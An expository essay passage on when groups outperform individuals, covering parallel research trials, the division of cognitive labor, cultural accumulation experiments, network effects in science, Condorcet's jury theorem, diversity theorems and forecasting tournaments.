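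Scherer objected that Nelson left out an obvious alternative, in which the Air Force builds one prototype, tests it, and starts another only if the first turns out poor. With up to three tries in sequence, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but the fighter takes 65.7 months. That plan is cheaper overall only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. In other calculations, Scherer found that a mixture of parallel and sequential trials did best. Spreading the trials over two periods was much more profitable than running them all at once, because an early success made the later trials unnecessary. Adding more periods helped little.

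The Manhattan Project needed to build the first atomic bombs quickly. Scherer recounts that in May 1942 the American authorities were supporting five ways of making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, and expected each to cost about $100 million. The ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge were the favorites in December 1941, but the centrifuge proved intractable, and the project cancelled its production plant in November 1942. The other four methods went into production. The project also pursued two bomb designs to the end, and used a uranium bomb at Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb of a different design at Nagasaki.

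The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from combining two of the methods, so this wasn't purely a case of keeping the best and discarding the rest. One success also doesn't prove that all the routes were necessary. But the centrifuge's failure is good evidence that the experts could not have safely picked a single route at the start.

Ellerman acknowledges that someone who favors a single approach can object that splitting the money may leave every project with too little to succeed. A horse doesn't run faster when more people bet on it, but a research project may well go better with more staff. Best-of-N arithmetic takes each attempt's quality as given, so it can't determine how many projects should share a fixed budget.

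### Adding contestants

Rivalry can also change how hard people try. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) studied 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve problems. The company divided each event's entrants into online rooms of up to 20 people and gave every room the same three problems and 75 minutes. Software scored the answers, so recognizing good ones was hardly an issue. Nearly all rooms had 15 to 20 contestants, and the number varied partly because some people signed up but didn't appear, so the researchers could compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, after allowing for differences in skill.

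Each additional contestant lowered the average score, which was about 283 points, by 4.6 points. The winning score fell by only 0.9, too little to distinguish from no change. Boudreau and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. With more rivals, each contestant has less chance of winning and makes less effort, but each additional attempt is also another chance at an exceptional answer. Going from 15 to 20 attempts raises e(N) by only about 0.13, so a small drop in effort can cancel the gain.

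Each extra contestant lowered the winning score by about 5.5 points on problems from a single field, such as geometry, which usually had a standard solution, but raised it by about 2.2 points on problems that combined several fields. One of these harder problems asked for the probability that a basketball team would score against defenders, and 47 of the 338 programmers who opened it solved it. The difference between the two types of problem fits the formula, since extra attempts are worth more when the results vary more. However, the evidence covers only a narrow range of group sizes, and people on a salary may not reduce their effort as contestants do.

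### Getting someone to try the unlikely approach

Left to themselves, people may all make the same attempt. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) gives the example of a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. They agree that X-rays give each chemist a better chance of success. Because they are rational, they all use X-rays, and they have yet to find the structure.

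Kitcher supposes that n people using a method have a probability p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ) of finding the answer. Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra simple, he also assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. In an example with 100 chemists, p is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and k is 0.1 for both. If all the chemists use X-rays, they have a 50 percent chance of success. The best division, with 53 on X-rays and 47 on models, raises the chance to 79.5 percent. A fifty-fourth chemist on X-rays would add almost nothing, even though every chemist still thinks X-rays are the better method.

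Now suppose that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A method becomes less attractive as more people use it, because they must share the chance of winning. Chemists will keep switching until neither method offers better odds, which happens when the number using each method is roughly proportional to its value of p. Here 63 choose X-rays and 37 choose models, giving the community a 79.2 percent chance of success, which is almost the best possible and much better than when the chemists cared only about the truth.

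A large community can still remain stuck on one approach if the alternative makes little progress until a critical mass of people have joined it, because the first person to switch gains nothing. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can solve this by taking their whole staff with them when they switch. A manager with authority over everyone could also assign people to the less promising method and pay them the same either way.

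Critics have concentrated on the assumption that Kitcher's prize-seeking chemists have a fair idea of each method's chances and of how many people are using it. Kitcher defends this as the kind of idealization that philosophers of science routinely make. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon disagree, and argue that slightly weaker assumptions change the result. They prefer to model scientists as explorers who learn about an unknown landscape only as they search it, according to Weisberg's summary of their project, also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*. That seems closer to real research, where the neglected approach may be one that nobody has thought of.

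The model also assumes that everyone can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that rewarding only the first discoverer discourages scientists from repeating each other's experiments, and repetition is how they find out which discoveries are real. A forum post, *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, objects that scientists who seek glory may also cheat, and suggests that Kitcher would answer that fraud can ruin a career. But that threat deters fraud only if somebody checks the results, and rewarding only the first discoverer gives scientists little reason to check.

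Competition can also attract too many people. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms may still duplicate too much. Kitcher took the number of chemists as fixed and asked only how they should divide themselves, but in an open race for a valuable patent, another firm may enter because it has a decent chance of winning, even if somebody else would almost certainly have made the same discovery a month later.

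## How do results build up beyond what any one person understands?

Best-of-N throws away every attempt except one. An organization can do much better through accumulation, which means keeping usable partial results, even from failed attempts, so that later work starts from them.

### A safe that clicks

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) imagines a safe whose lock has ten dials with 100 settings each. There are 10²⁰ combinations, so a burglar who tries them blindly needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ tries on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time. Each dial then takes about 50 tries on average, so the whole lock takes about 500.

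Extra people can't make up for the missing clicks. If eight billion people each had a copy of the silent safe and divided the combinations among themselves, each would need about six billion tries on average before somebody opened one. At one try a second, that would take almost 200 years. With clicks, a single burglar needs only about eight minutes. Ten people each working on one dial would take about a minute and a half, because the slowest of them would need about 90 tries.

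Opening the safe takes about 66 bits of optimization power, and eight billion people guessing in parallel supply only half of that. If each dial clicks when it is set correctly, the burglar gains 6.6 bits from each dial and keeps them, so the numbers of tries needed for the ten dials add up instead of multiplying.

This works only because each dial can be tested separately and its correct setting doesn't depend on the others. If turning the second dial changed the correct setting of the first, a click would be of little use. Most real problems fall between these two cases, and Simon warns that the safe may exaggerate the savings because every arrangement in it is equally likely.

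His other example, about two watchmakers, is more conservative. Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so a phone call costs him only the unit in his hands. If p is the chance of an interruption while adding any one part, the average number of parts a watchmaker must handle to finish a unit of n parts is

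parts handled = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) ÷ p

If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 each time a part is added, Tempus handles an average of about 2.3 million parts per finished watch. Hora, who builds each watch from 111 units of ten, handles about 1,170. Simon estimated that Tempus would take 4,000 times as long as Hora, but the formula gives about 2,000. Simon's figure is higher because he counted only five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, although about nine in ten attempts reach the full ten.

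The advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If p is 1 in 1,000, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. Stable units matter most when a job takes much longer than people can work on it without interruption, and a job that takes longer than a career is certain to be interrupted. Simon extends the point to problem solving, where a partial result that people can recognize as progress serves the same purpose as Hora's finished unit.

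### Improving a wheel without understanding it

A burglar can open a lock by listening for clicks, without knowing how the lock works. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes an experiment by Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and other researchers of cultural change, which tested whether people could improve a physical device in the same way. The device was a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, which rolled down a sloping track one meter long. French university students had five tries each at making it roll faster. They worked in 14 chains of five people, and everyone after the first person in a chain saw the previous person's last two arrangements and how fast each had gone.

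The wheels' average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 meters an hour for the first student in each chain to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70 percent of the gap. After their tries, the students predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs. The first students scored 4.6 on average and the fifth 4.5, so their understanding of the wheels had not improved even though the wheels had become much faster.

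In another 14 chains, each student could also write down a theory for the next student. The theories did not make the wheels faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's center of mass sits when it starts. Most students who inherited a useful theory got one that covered only one of these factors. They came to understand that factor better and the second one worse, probably because they stopped trying wheels that would have taught them about the second.

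The anthropologist Olivier Morin objects that imperfect understanding is still understanding. The students avoided arrangements that would obviously have slowed the wheel, so they weren't moving the weights at random. Boyd accepts that intelligence plays some part but thinks the evidence favors accumulation. Both seem right about this experiment, since the students' intuitions narrowed the search and passing results along the chain preserved what worked. But the task made accumulation easy because every run ended with an exact speed. Someone improving a farming method may wait a year for a result and then not know whether to credit the method or the weather.

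### When groups copy too soon

The students in the chains could learn from only one person, but in most organizations people can see what many colleagues are doing. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested whether people in that position should copy whatever works best, using a computer game about finding a remedy for a virus. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students took part, in groups of six.

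Each player had 72 tries at mixing three ingredients. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures each unlocked a new ingredient and opened a separate path, A or B, where better mixtures unlocked more ingredients. After three steps on either path, a player could go further only by combining the third ingredient from path A with the third from path B. In half the groups, everyone saw everyone else's mixtures after every try. The other groups were split into three pairs. Partners saw only each other's mixtures until halfway through, when players began occasionally visiting other pairs.

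| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Found the third ingredient on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Found the third ingredient on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Found both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups did better at first. Their players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two tries of its discovery, so the whole group advanced quickly along one path. By then, starting on the other path offered much smaller rewards, and nobody went back to it. The connected groups found their best mixture after only 35 tries on average. The separated pairs were slower, but they often took different paths, and all seven groups that found both ingredients went on to combine them.

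There were only twelve groups of each kind, but the difference is too large to attribute to luck. If connection made no difference, all seven successes would fall among the partly connected groups only about once in 440 times. It is less certain how far the result extends beyond the game. The researchers designed the game so that progress required two paths, and they note that an earlier experiment found that better-connected groups did better on a hard search. Players in that task could jump to any point on a map at any time, so an early mistake didn't trap them.

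The game also made copying effortless. Outside the laboratory, a small isolated group may forget what it knows, so Derex and Boyd expect the best arrangement to lie between full connection and isolation. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) also concludes that intermediate levels of fragmentation help accumulation most. Ellerman drew similar advice from animal breeders.

### Scientists who hear too much

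Sharing results can do harm even when nobody copies anyone and everyone reasons correctly from the evidence. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment that is well understood and a new one that is better, though nobody knows this yet. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment that seems more promising, so only the last two try the new one.

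Suppose both get slightly discouraging results, of a kind that has a 40 percent chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse. If the new treatment is better, both results will be discouraging 16 percent of the time. If all four researchers hear both results, their estimates fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. They all now prefer the old treatment, and since they learn nothing about the new one while using the old one, they never find out that they were wrong. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56, and she would have kept using the new treatment.

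Zollman simulated larger groups thousands of times. In some groups, every researcher saw everyone's results. In others, the researchers formed a circle and saw only their two neighbors' results. The circles were slower but more often settled on the better treatment, because a run of unlucky results reached only a few people at once. Philosophers now call this the Zollman effect.

Later work has narrowed this result considerably. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, point out that in Zollman's simulations the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. When they raised the new treatment's success rate to 51 percent, with ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the circle's advantage was under two percentage points. At 52.5 percent it disappeared. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With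 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs and the circle in all of them, but the fully connected group took 20 rounds on average and the circle took 1,977.

The effect therefore needs a small community, little data and options that are hard to tell apart. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) found a similar pattern: wrong consensus arose only in the fully connected network, and only on harder problems. But ignoring data does the most harm in such situations. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend other remedies, such as requiring more evidence before dropping a theory, or having some people keep testing the unpopular option. Both let scientists use everything they know, so they seem better advice for an organization than restricting who may talk to whom.

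Copying is riskier when people can't measure success well. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports 2,301 simulations in which artificial scientists ran experiments, built theories and borrowed parts of each other's. Each scientist judged a theory by how well it fitted the data already collected, while the researchers could also see how well it fitted the simulated world. When scientists strongly preferred to copy theories that looked successful, the worst quarter of theories improved, the best quarter got worse, and the average hardly changed. Some theories fitted the collected data well but the simulated world poorly, and other scientists copied them.

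These artificial scientists tested each theory on the same observations they had used to build it, so they accepted theories more readily than real scientists need to. A real research group can test a theory's predictions against data nobody has seen. The simulation is a fair warning for groups that can't or don't do this.

What people tell each other also matters. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates the eighteenth-century dispute over whether burning things give off a substance called phlogiston or take in oxygen. Half the agents observed how much gas a burning substance absorbed, which both theories could explain, and half observed its change in weight, which favored oxygen. When the agents shared only what each theory predicted, the gas observers kept believing in phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they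 favored each theory, both halves settled on oxygen. More communication helped in this case because one half had evidence that the other lacked.

### The collective brain

Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna, who study cultural evolution, describe a society as a collective brain. They argue that new ideas come mostly from people combining and slightly changing what they have learned from others, so a society's inventiveness depends on how many people it connects and how accurately they pass on what they know. In their view, individuals are clever mainly because of what they inherit from their culture.

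The forum post *Limits to Learning*, which draws on Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, argues that even intelligent people depend on knowledge built up over generations. European explorers starved in the Arctic, where Inuit families lived, because they didn't know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make suitable clothes. They were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit, and their lives depended on finding a solution, but they couldn't reproduce the results of many generations of trial and error in one winter. Romans used clumsy numerals for centuries without inventing the ones that children now learn at school. Einstein used Maxwell's equations and Riemann's geometry to develop general relativity, and no one could have produced it without something like them.

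There is a strong argument that what people can do depends on what they have learned from others. Without that knowledge, a modern engineer could not make a bicycle, or probably even a good rope. Comparing an organization with a single person is therefore harder than it looks, because millions of people, most of them now dead, have already helped that person.

It does a worse job of explaining differences between people who share the same inheritance. Thousands of physicists had access to the same equations as Einstein. The post answers that the ideas simply happened to combine first in his brain, but it gives no evidence that the others were about to combine them too. It also claims that humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence. But even if the human advantage lies mostly in learning from others, an individual brain still has to be capable of learning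 a language or algebra.

The post describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, as an exception to the need for inherited knowledge. In a matter of days, it surpassed what people had learned about the game over centuries. The post attributes this to self-play, which gave the program virtually unlimited data. Every game ended in a clear win or loss, so the program could generate its own feedback through trial and error, which an Arctic explorer could not do safely.

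### Did Tasmania lose its tools because its population was small?

If societies think collectively, a smaller one should be able to maintain fewer skills. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, applied this idea to Tasmania, which rising seas separated from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 tools, while people on the Australian side of the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Archaeologists have found Tasmanian bone tools at least 18,000 years old, but such tools become rarer in later layers and disappear about 3,500 years ago. Henrich thinks the islanders probably also lost warm fitted clothing, which they may have made with the bone tools.

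His model is best-of-N repeated every generation. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation, and most of them do worse. Let α be how far the most common result falls short of the original, and β how widely the results vary. With the lopsided bell curve that Henrich uses (a Gumbel distribution), the best of N learners beats the most common result by β(ln N + 0.577) on average, so

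change in skill per generation = β(ln N + 0.577) − α

A large population has enough learners for a few to equal or surpass the person they copy. In a small one, even the best learner usually falls a little short, and the skill decays. The break-even population is e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 600 learners for a skill with an α/β of 7 and about 1,700 for one with an α/β of 8. A society of 1,000 would therefore improve the first skill and gradually lose the second, without anyone becoming less intelligent. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* adds that small societies also have fewer inventors to replace what they lose.

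In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In most small societies that anthropologists have studied, children learn chiefly from their parents. In simulations where they learn only from their parents, the link between population size and skill disappears. People can also practice more to make up for a shortage of gifted learners. A village whose net fishing falls from 100 fish a day to 90 could keep using nets and make up the difference by trading or eating something else, or it could manage on 90 if it has fewer people to feed.

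The archaeology is also disputed. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), a summary of the same research from one of the institutions behind it, reports that the Tasmanian record doesn't fit the model's predictions and that no data show modern human behavior emerging while populations were growing. It is even uncertain whether Tasmanians once fished and then stopped, because the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replies that his argument doesn't depend on fishing, since never developing it would be just as puzzling on a cold coast. Defenders of the population-size view also object that its critics overlooked studies linking population to rates of innovation. Henrich (2006) explains that by "skill" he meant knowledge as well as dexterity, which makes the model cover more but doesn't answer the point about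 parents.

The model shows that a society can lose hard-to-copy skills just by having fewer people to learn from, but not that this happened in Tasmania. The warming that raised the seas also made fitted clothing less necessary, and with only one island to study, we can't separate the effect of less need from the effect of fewer people. Population size is also unlikely to be a sufficient explanation by itself, because patterns of contact made a difference in Derex and Boyd's groups of six.

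### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Large countries with written records lose skills too. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. The government needed more Fogbank when it began refurbishing the W76 around 2000, but the plant had kept few records of the process, and nearly everyone who knew how to run it had retired or left.

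Engineers built a new plant and reconstructed the old method as well as they could, but the product had faults. They eventually traced the faults to an ingredient that modern methods cleaned more thoroughly, which removed an impurity the process depended on. They didn't make usable Fogbank again until 2008. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even a careful record of everything they knew would have left it out.

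## When does a group judge or solve problems better than its best member?

Building on other people's results takes time. A committee that has to decide something this afternoon can only combine what its members already think, and the simplest way to do that is to vote.

### Majorities

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than the people in it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter independently has the same chance, p, of choosing the correct one. According to WordDisk's *Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, if p is above 1/2, adding voters raises the majority's chance of being right toward 100 percent. If p is below 1/2, adding voters lowers that chance, so the best jury is one person.

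Take three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time. All three are right 21.6 percent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 percent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. For any odd number of voters n, the calculation adds up every way in which more than half of them can be right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

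| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Easy and misleading questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 64% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% | 70% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 61% |

The last column shows the effect of shared errors. Six questions in ten are easy, and each voter has an 80 percent chance of getting them right. The other four are misleading, and the chance drops to 40 percent. People still vote independently on each question, but they tend to go wrong on the same ones. A group of seven is the most accurate. A large crowd gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, which makes it less accurate than a single voter.

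Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos found the same pattern, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018). They note that real committees rarely exceed 30 or 40 members, and suggest that small groups do well when most tasks are easy but a few, such as elections with surprising results, mislead most people. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion from models in which people use several cues and some of their information is correlated. Random variation sometimes lets a small group avoid an error that a large group would make almost every time.

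Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) are more optimistic about crowds. They replace Condorcet's assumption of independence with one they consider easier to defend, and prove that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. The disagreement is partly about how often questions mislead people. If only one in ten of the example's questions is misleading, 101 voters are right about 90 percent of the time and a single voter 76 percent. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann also argue that competence and independence are in tension. People often become well informed by reading the same reports, for instance, and then share the reports' mistakes.

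Condorcet's voters are all equally able, so no member is better than the rest. Suppose instead that ten people are each right 60 percent of the time and an eleventh, the expert, is right 90 percent of the time. A simple majority is right 81 percent of the time, so the group would do better to let the expert decide. It can do slightly better still by weighting the votes. If the voters are independent and neither answer is likelier at the outset, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is about 2.2 for the expert and 0.4 for each of the others. The group then follows the expert unless at least eight of the ten others disagree, and it is right 90.6 percent of the time, less than one percentage point more often than the expert alone.

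### Averages and diversity

When the answer is a number, a group can average its members' guesses. Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, popularized an identity that describes how well this works:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − diversity

Diversity here is the variance of the guesses, the average squared distance between each guess and the group's average. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and four people guess 90, 100, 120 and 130. Their average guess is 110, which has a squared error of 100. The individual squared errors are 100, 0, 400 and 900, which average 350, and the diversity is 250.

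The identity is true of any set of guesses, and diversity can't be negative, so the average guess never has a larger squared error than the members have on average. But the second person guessed exactly right, so the average didn't beat the best member. The average beats the best member only when diversity is larger than the gap between the members' average squared error and the best member's. This is most likely when people are about equally good and err in different directions. Adding diversity doesn't help by itself. If the last person had guessed 210 instead of 130, diversity would have risen from 250 to 2,250, and the average would have been wrong by 30 sweets instead of 10.

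Page and the economist Lu Hong also proved a theorem about problem solving, summed up in the slogan "diversity trumps ability". It concerns a large pool of problem solvers drawn at random from a population. Under certain conditions, a big enough group picked at random from that pool will almost certainly do better than an equally big group of the pool's best individual performers. The main conditions are that everyone agrees which solutions are better, nobody makes a solution worse, nobody can always find the best solution alone, and for any solution that isn't the best, somebody can improve it.

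For example, suppose a problem has four solutions, A, B, C and D, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ada can get from A or B to C, but gets stuck there. Ben can get from A to B and from C to D, but gets stuck at B. Averaged over the four possible starting points, Ada scores 3.25 points and Ben 3. Two people who think exactly like Ada still average 3.25, because they get stuck in the same place. Ada and Ben together always reach D, because each can improve on the solution where the other gets stuck.

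In a large enough pool, the top performers are all copies of the single best type, like the two Adas. A large random group contains every type, so somebody always has the next step. Page had written that the theorem's claim was true in the way that 1+1=2 is true. Critics object that the assumptions contain nearly all of the conclusion, since one group consists of clones and the other has someone who can fix anything. Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, published a critique of the theorem, and The College Fix, a campus news site, quotes her calling it "an example of the misuse of mathematics in the social sciences".

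*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, calls her mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but finds value in her discussion of the role of random selection. Even if the theorem is valid, it can be a poor guide to hiring, because real experts aren't identical and a person picked at random may have nothing to add to their work. The theorem also leaves out the recognition limit by assuming that Ada sees at once that Ben's solution is better than hers.

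### Forecasting world events

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament among five university-based groups. The Good Judgment Project won, and it also ran experiments on its own volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, when forecasters gave probabilities for 199 events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

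The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who says an event is 90 percent likely scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join an online team that shared information and arguments. In the first year, people working alone did better if they saw others' forecasts, and team members did better still. In the second year, the project also put the top 2 percent of the first year's forecasters, 60 "superforecasters", into five teams of twelve. The second-year scores below are for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

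| Second-year forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Working in teams lowered the error of untrained forecasters by about 18 percent in the middle weeks. Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* puts the overall benefit at roughly 10 percent. A training module of about 45 minutes had a smaller effect. These scores are averages over individual forecasters, so they show that being in a team made the typical member more accurate, not that a team beat its best member.

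The superforecasters' error in the middle weeks was about a third lower than that of trained people in ordinary teams. It is hard to say how much of this came from selecting them and how much from putting them together, because the project had no comparable group of top forecasters working alone. They also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. But they weren't merely lucky, since lucky people's scores should have slipped back towards the average the following year. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, reports that this didn't happen two years in a row.

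The project then combined the forecasts with an algorithm that gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts and pushed the result towards 0 or 100 percent. The last step makes sense when people have different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at even odds, see separate evidence, and each conclude that an event is 70 percent likely. Multiplying their odds of 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9, or about 84 percent, while a plain average would stay at 70. If both had read the same report, 70 percent would be right. The size of the push should therefore depend on how much information the forecasters share.

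Mellers and colleagues credit this mixture of psychology and statistics with the best forecasts in the tournament two years in a row. They don't compare the combined forecast with the best individuals' forecasts, so the result doesn't show whether the crowd beat its best members. Some of the results about teams are disputed. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and when. Mellers and colleagues adjusted for this and still found benefits. But *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalyzes the data with a model of each forecaster's underlying ability and argues that uncontrolled differences in method affected the conclusions.

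Teams could also be wrong together. One question was whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent and lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

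### What a group of solvers ought to achieve

Answers to a riddle can't be averaged the way forecasts can. To measure how well groups solve problems, the psychologist Ivan Steiner compared what a group did with what its members could have done. In his 1972 account, he called the shortfall "process loss" and attributed it to poor coordination or weak motivation.

A group's potential performance depends on the task. On an additive task, such as a tug-of-war, it is the sum of the members' efforts. On a disjunctive task, such as a riddle, it is the best member's performance. On a conjunctive task, such as climbing while roped together, the group can move only as fast as its slowest member. On a discretionary task, the group chooses how to combine its members' contributions.

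For riddles, Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon proposed a baseline in the 1950s. If each of k people has an independent chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Four people who each solve 30 percent of problems should solve 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent, between them. A real group of four that solves 60 percent does twice as well as any member would alone, but it loses about a fifth of the solutions its members could have found. Perhaps one member had the answer and the others talked them out of it. If a group accepts a correct answer only 80 percent of the time, its expected score falls from 76 to 61 percent.

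To test whether talking helps, researchers compare a group with a nominal group, in which the same number of people work apart and somebody combines their results afterwards. This baseline is harder to beat than the best member because a different person can be the best on each problem. Over a series of problems, a group can beat every member just by collecting the answers each one finds.

People who brainstorm together produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately, according to experiments by Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe in 1987 and a review by Brian Mullen and colleagues in 1991. The main reason seems to be that only one person can talk at a time, and the others forget or drop ideas while they wait. A brainstorming group may still produce more ideas than its best member. In one recent task, thinking of categories for food, groups of three or six produced 1.6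 times as many ideas as the best of the same number of individuals. But three equally productive people working apart could produce up to three times as many ideas as any one of them, if none of their ideas overlapped.

### Groups that beat their best members

In the University of Illinois study, groups of three outperformed the best of three students working alone on letters-to-numbers problems. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in a hidden order. Solvers propose sums in letters, receive the answers in letters, and try to work out the code in as few turns as possible. Adding all ten letters is a better first move than adding A + B, which gives only one small clue. The ten letters always total 45, so the two letters in the answer stand for 4 and 5.

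Anyone who hears that trick can see that it works, so the group adopts it. Laughlin called this pattern "truth wins". According to the British Psychological Society, the groups solved the problems faster than the individuals and used more sophisticated equations. Groups of four or five did no better than groups of three.

Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found much the same with arithmetic puzzles in which letters replace digits. Trios reasoned better than pairs or single people, and beat the best individuals in nominal groups, whose members work separately. Both kinds of problem let solvers discover mistakes quickly. They are also both logic puzzles about numbers, so the two results are less independent than they look.

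In *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration in performing* (2023), pairs improved with practice but in most situations did no better than individuals. People who had trained alone lost speed and efficiency when they switched to working in pairs, and this loss was consistently larger than the gain from having a partner. The exception was the hardest tasks, where a second well-trained person improved accuracy.

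In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of difficulty directly. Participants assigned imaginary students to rooms, trying to please the students while obeying rules about who could live near whom. Adding students, rooms and rules made the task more complex without changing its nature. Groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one on complex versions, but not on simple ones. According to *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform*, a summary by the Computational Social Science Lab, which ran the study, the groups' solutions got worse as complexity rose, but their gain in speed more than made up for it.

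Whether these groups beat their best members therefore depends on how much speed matters. A hotel manager might want the group when guests are waiting in the lobby, but the best individual when planning next year's conference.

In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of task to 85 participants, most of them students, and got the opposite result. Collaboration helped on simple problems involving six students and two rules, and hurt on complex ones involving eight students and eight rules. The study was small, with seven groups of three at each level. The two studies may also conflict less than they seem to, because this one scored the quality of solutions, and the earlier groups had been weak on that measure when problems were complex. Group members in this study could see and hear each other, whereas those in the earlier one typed, and conversation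 may have been a distraction.

### Are some groups generally smarter than others?

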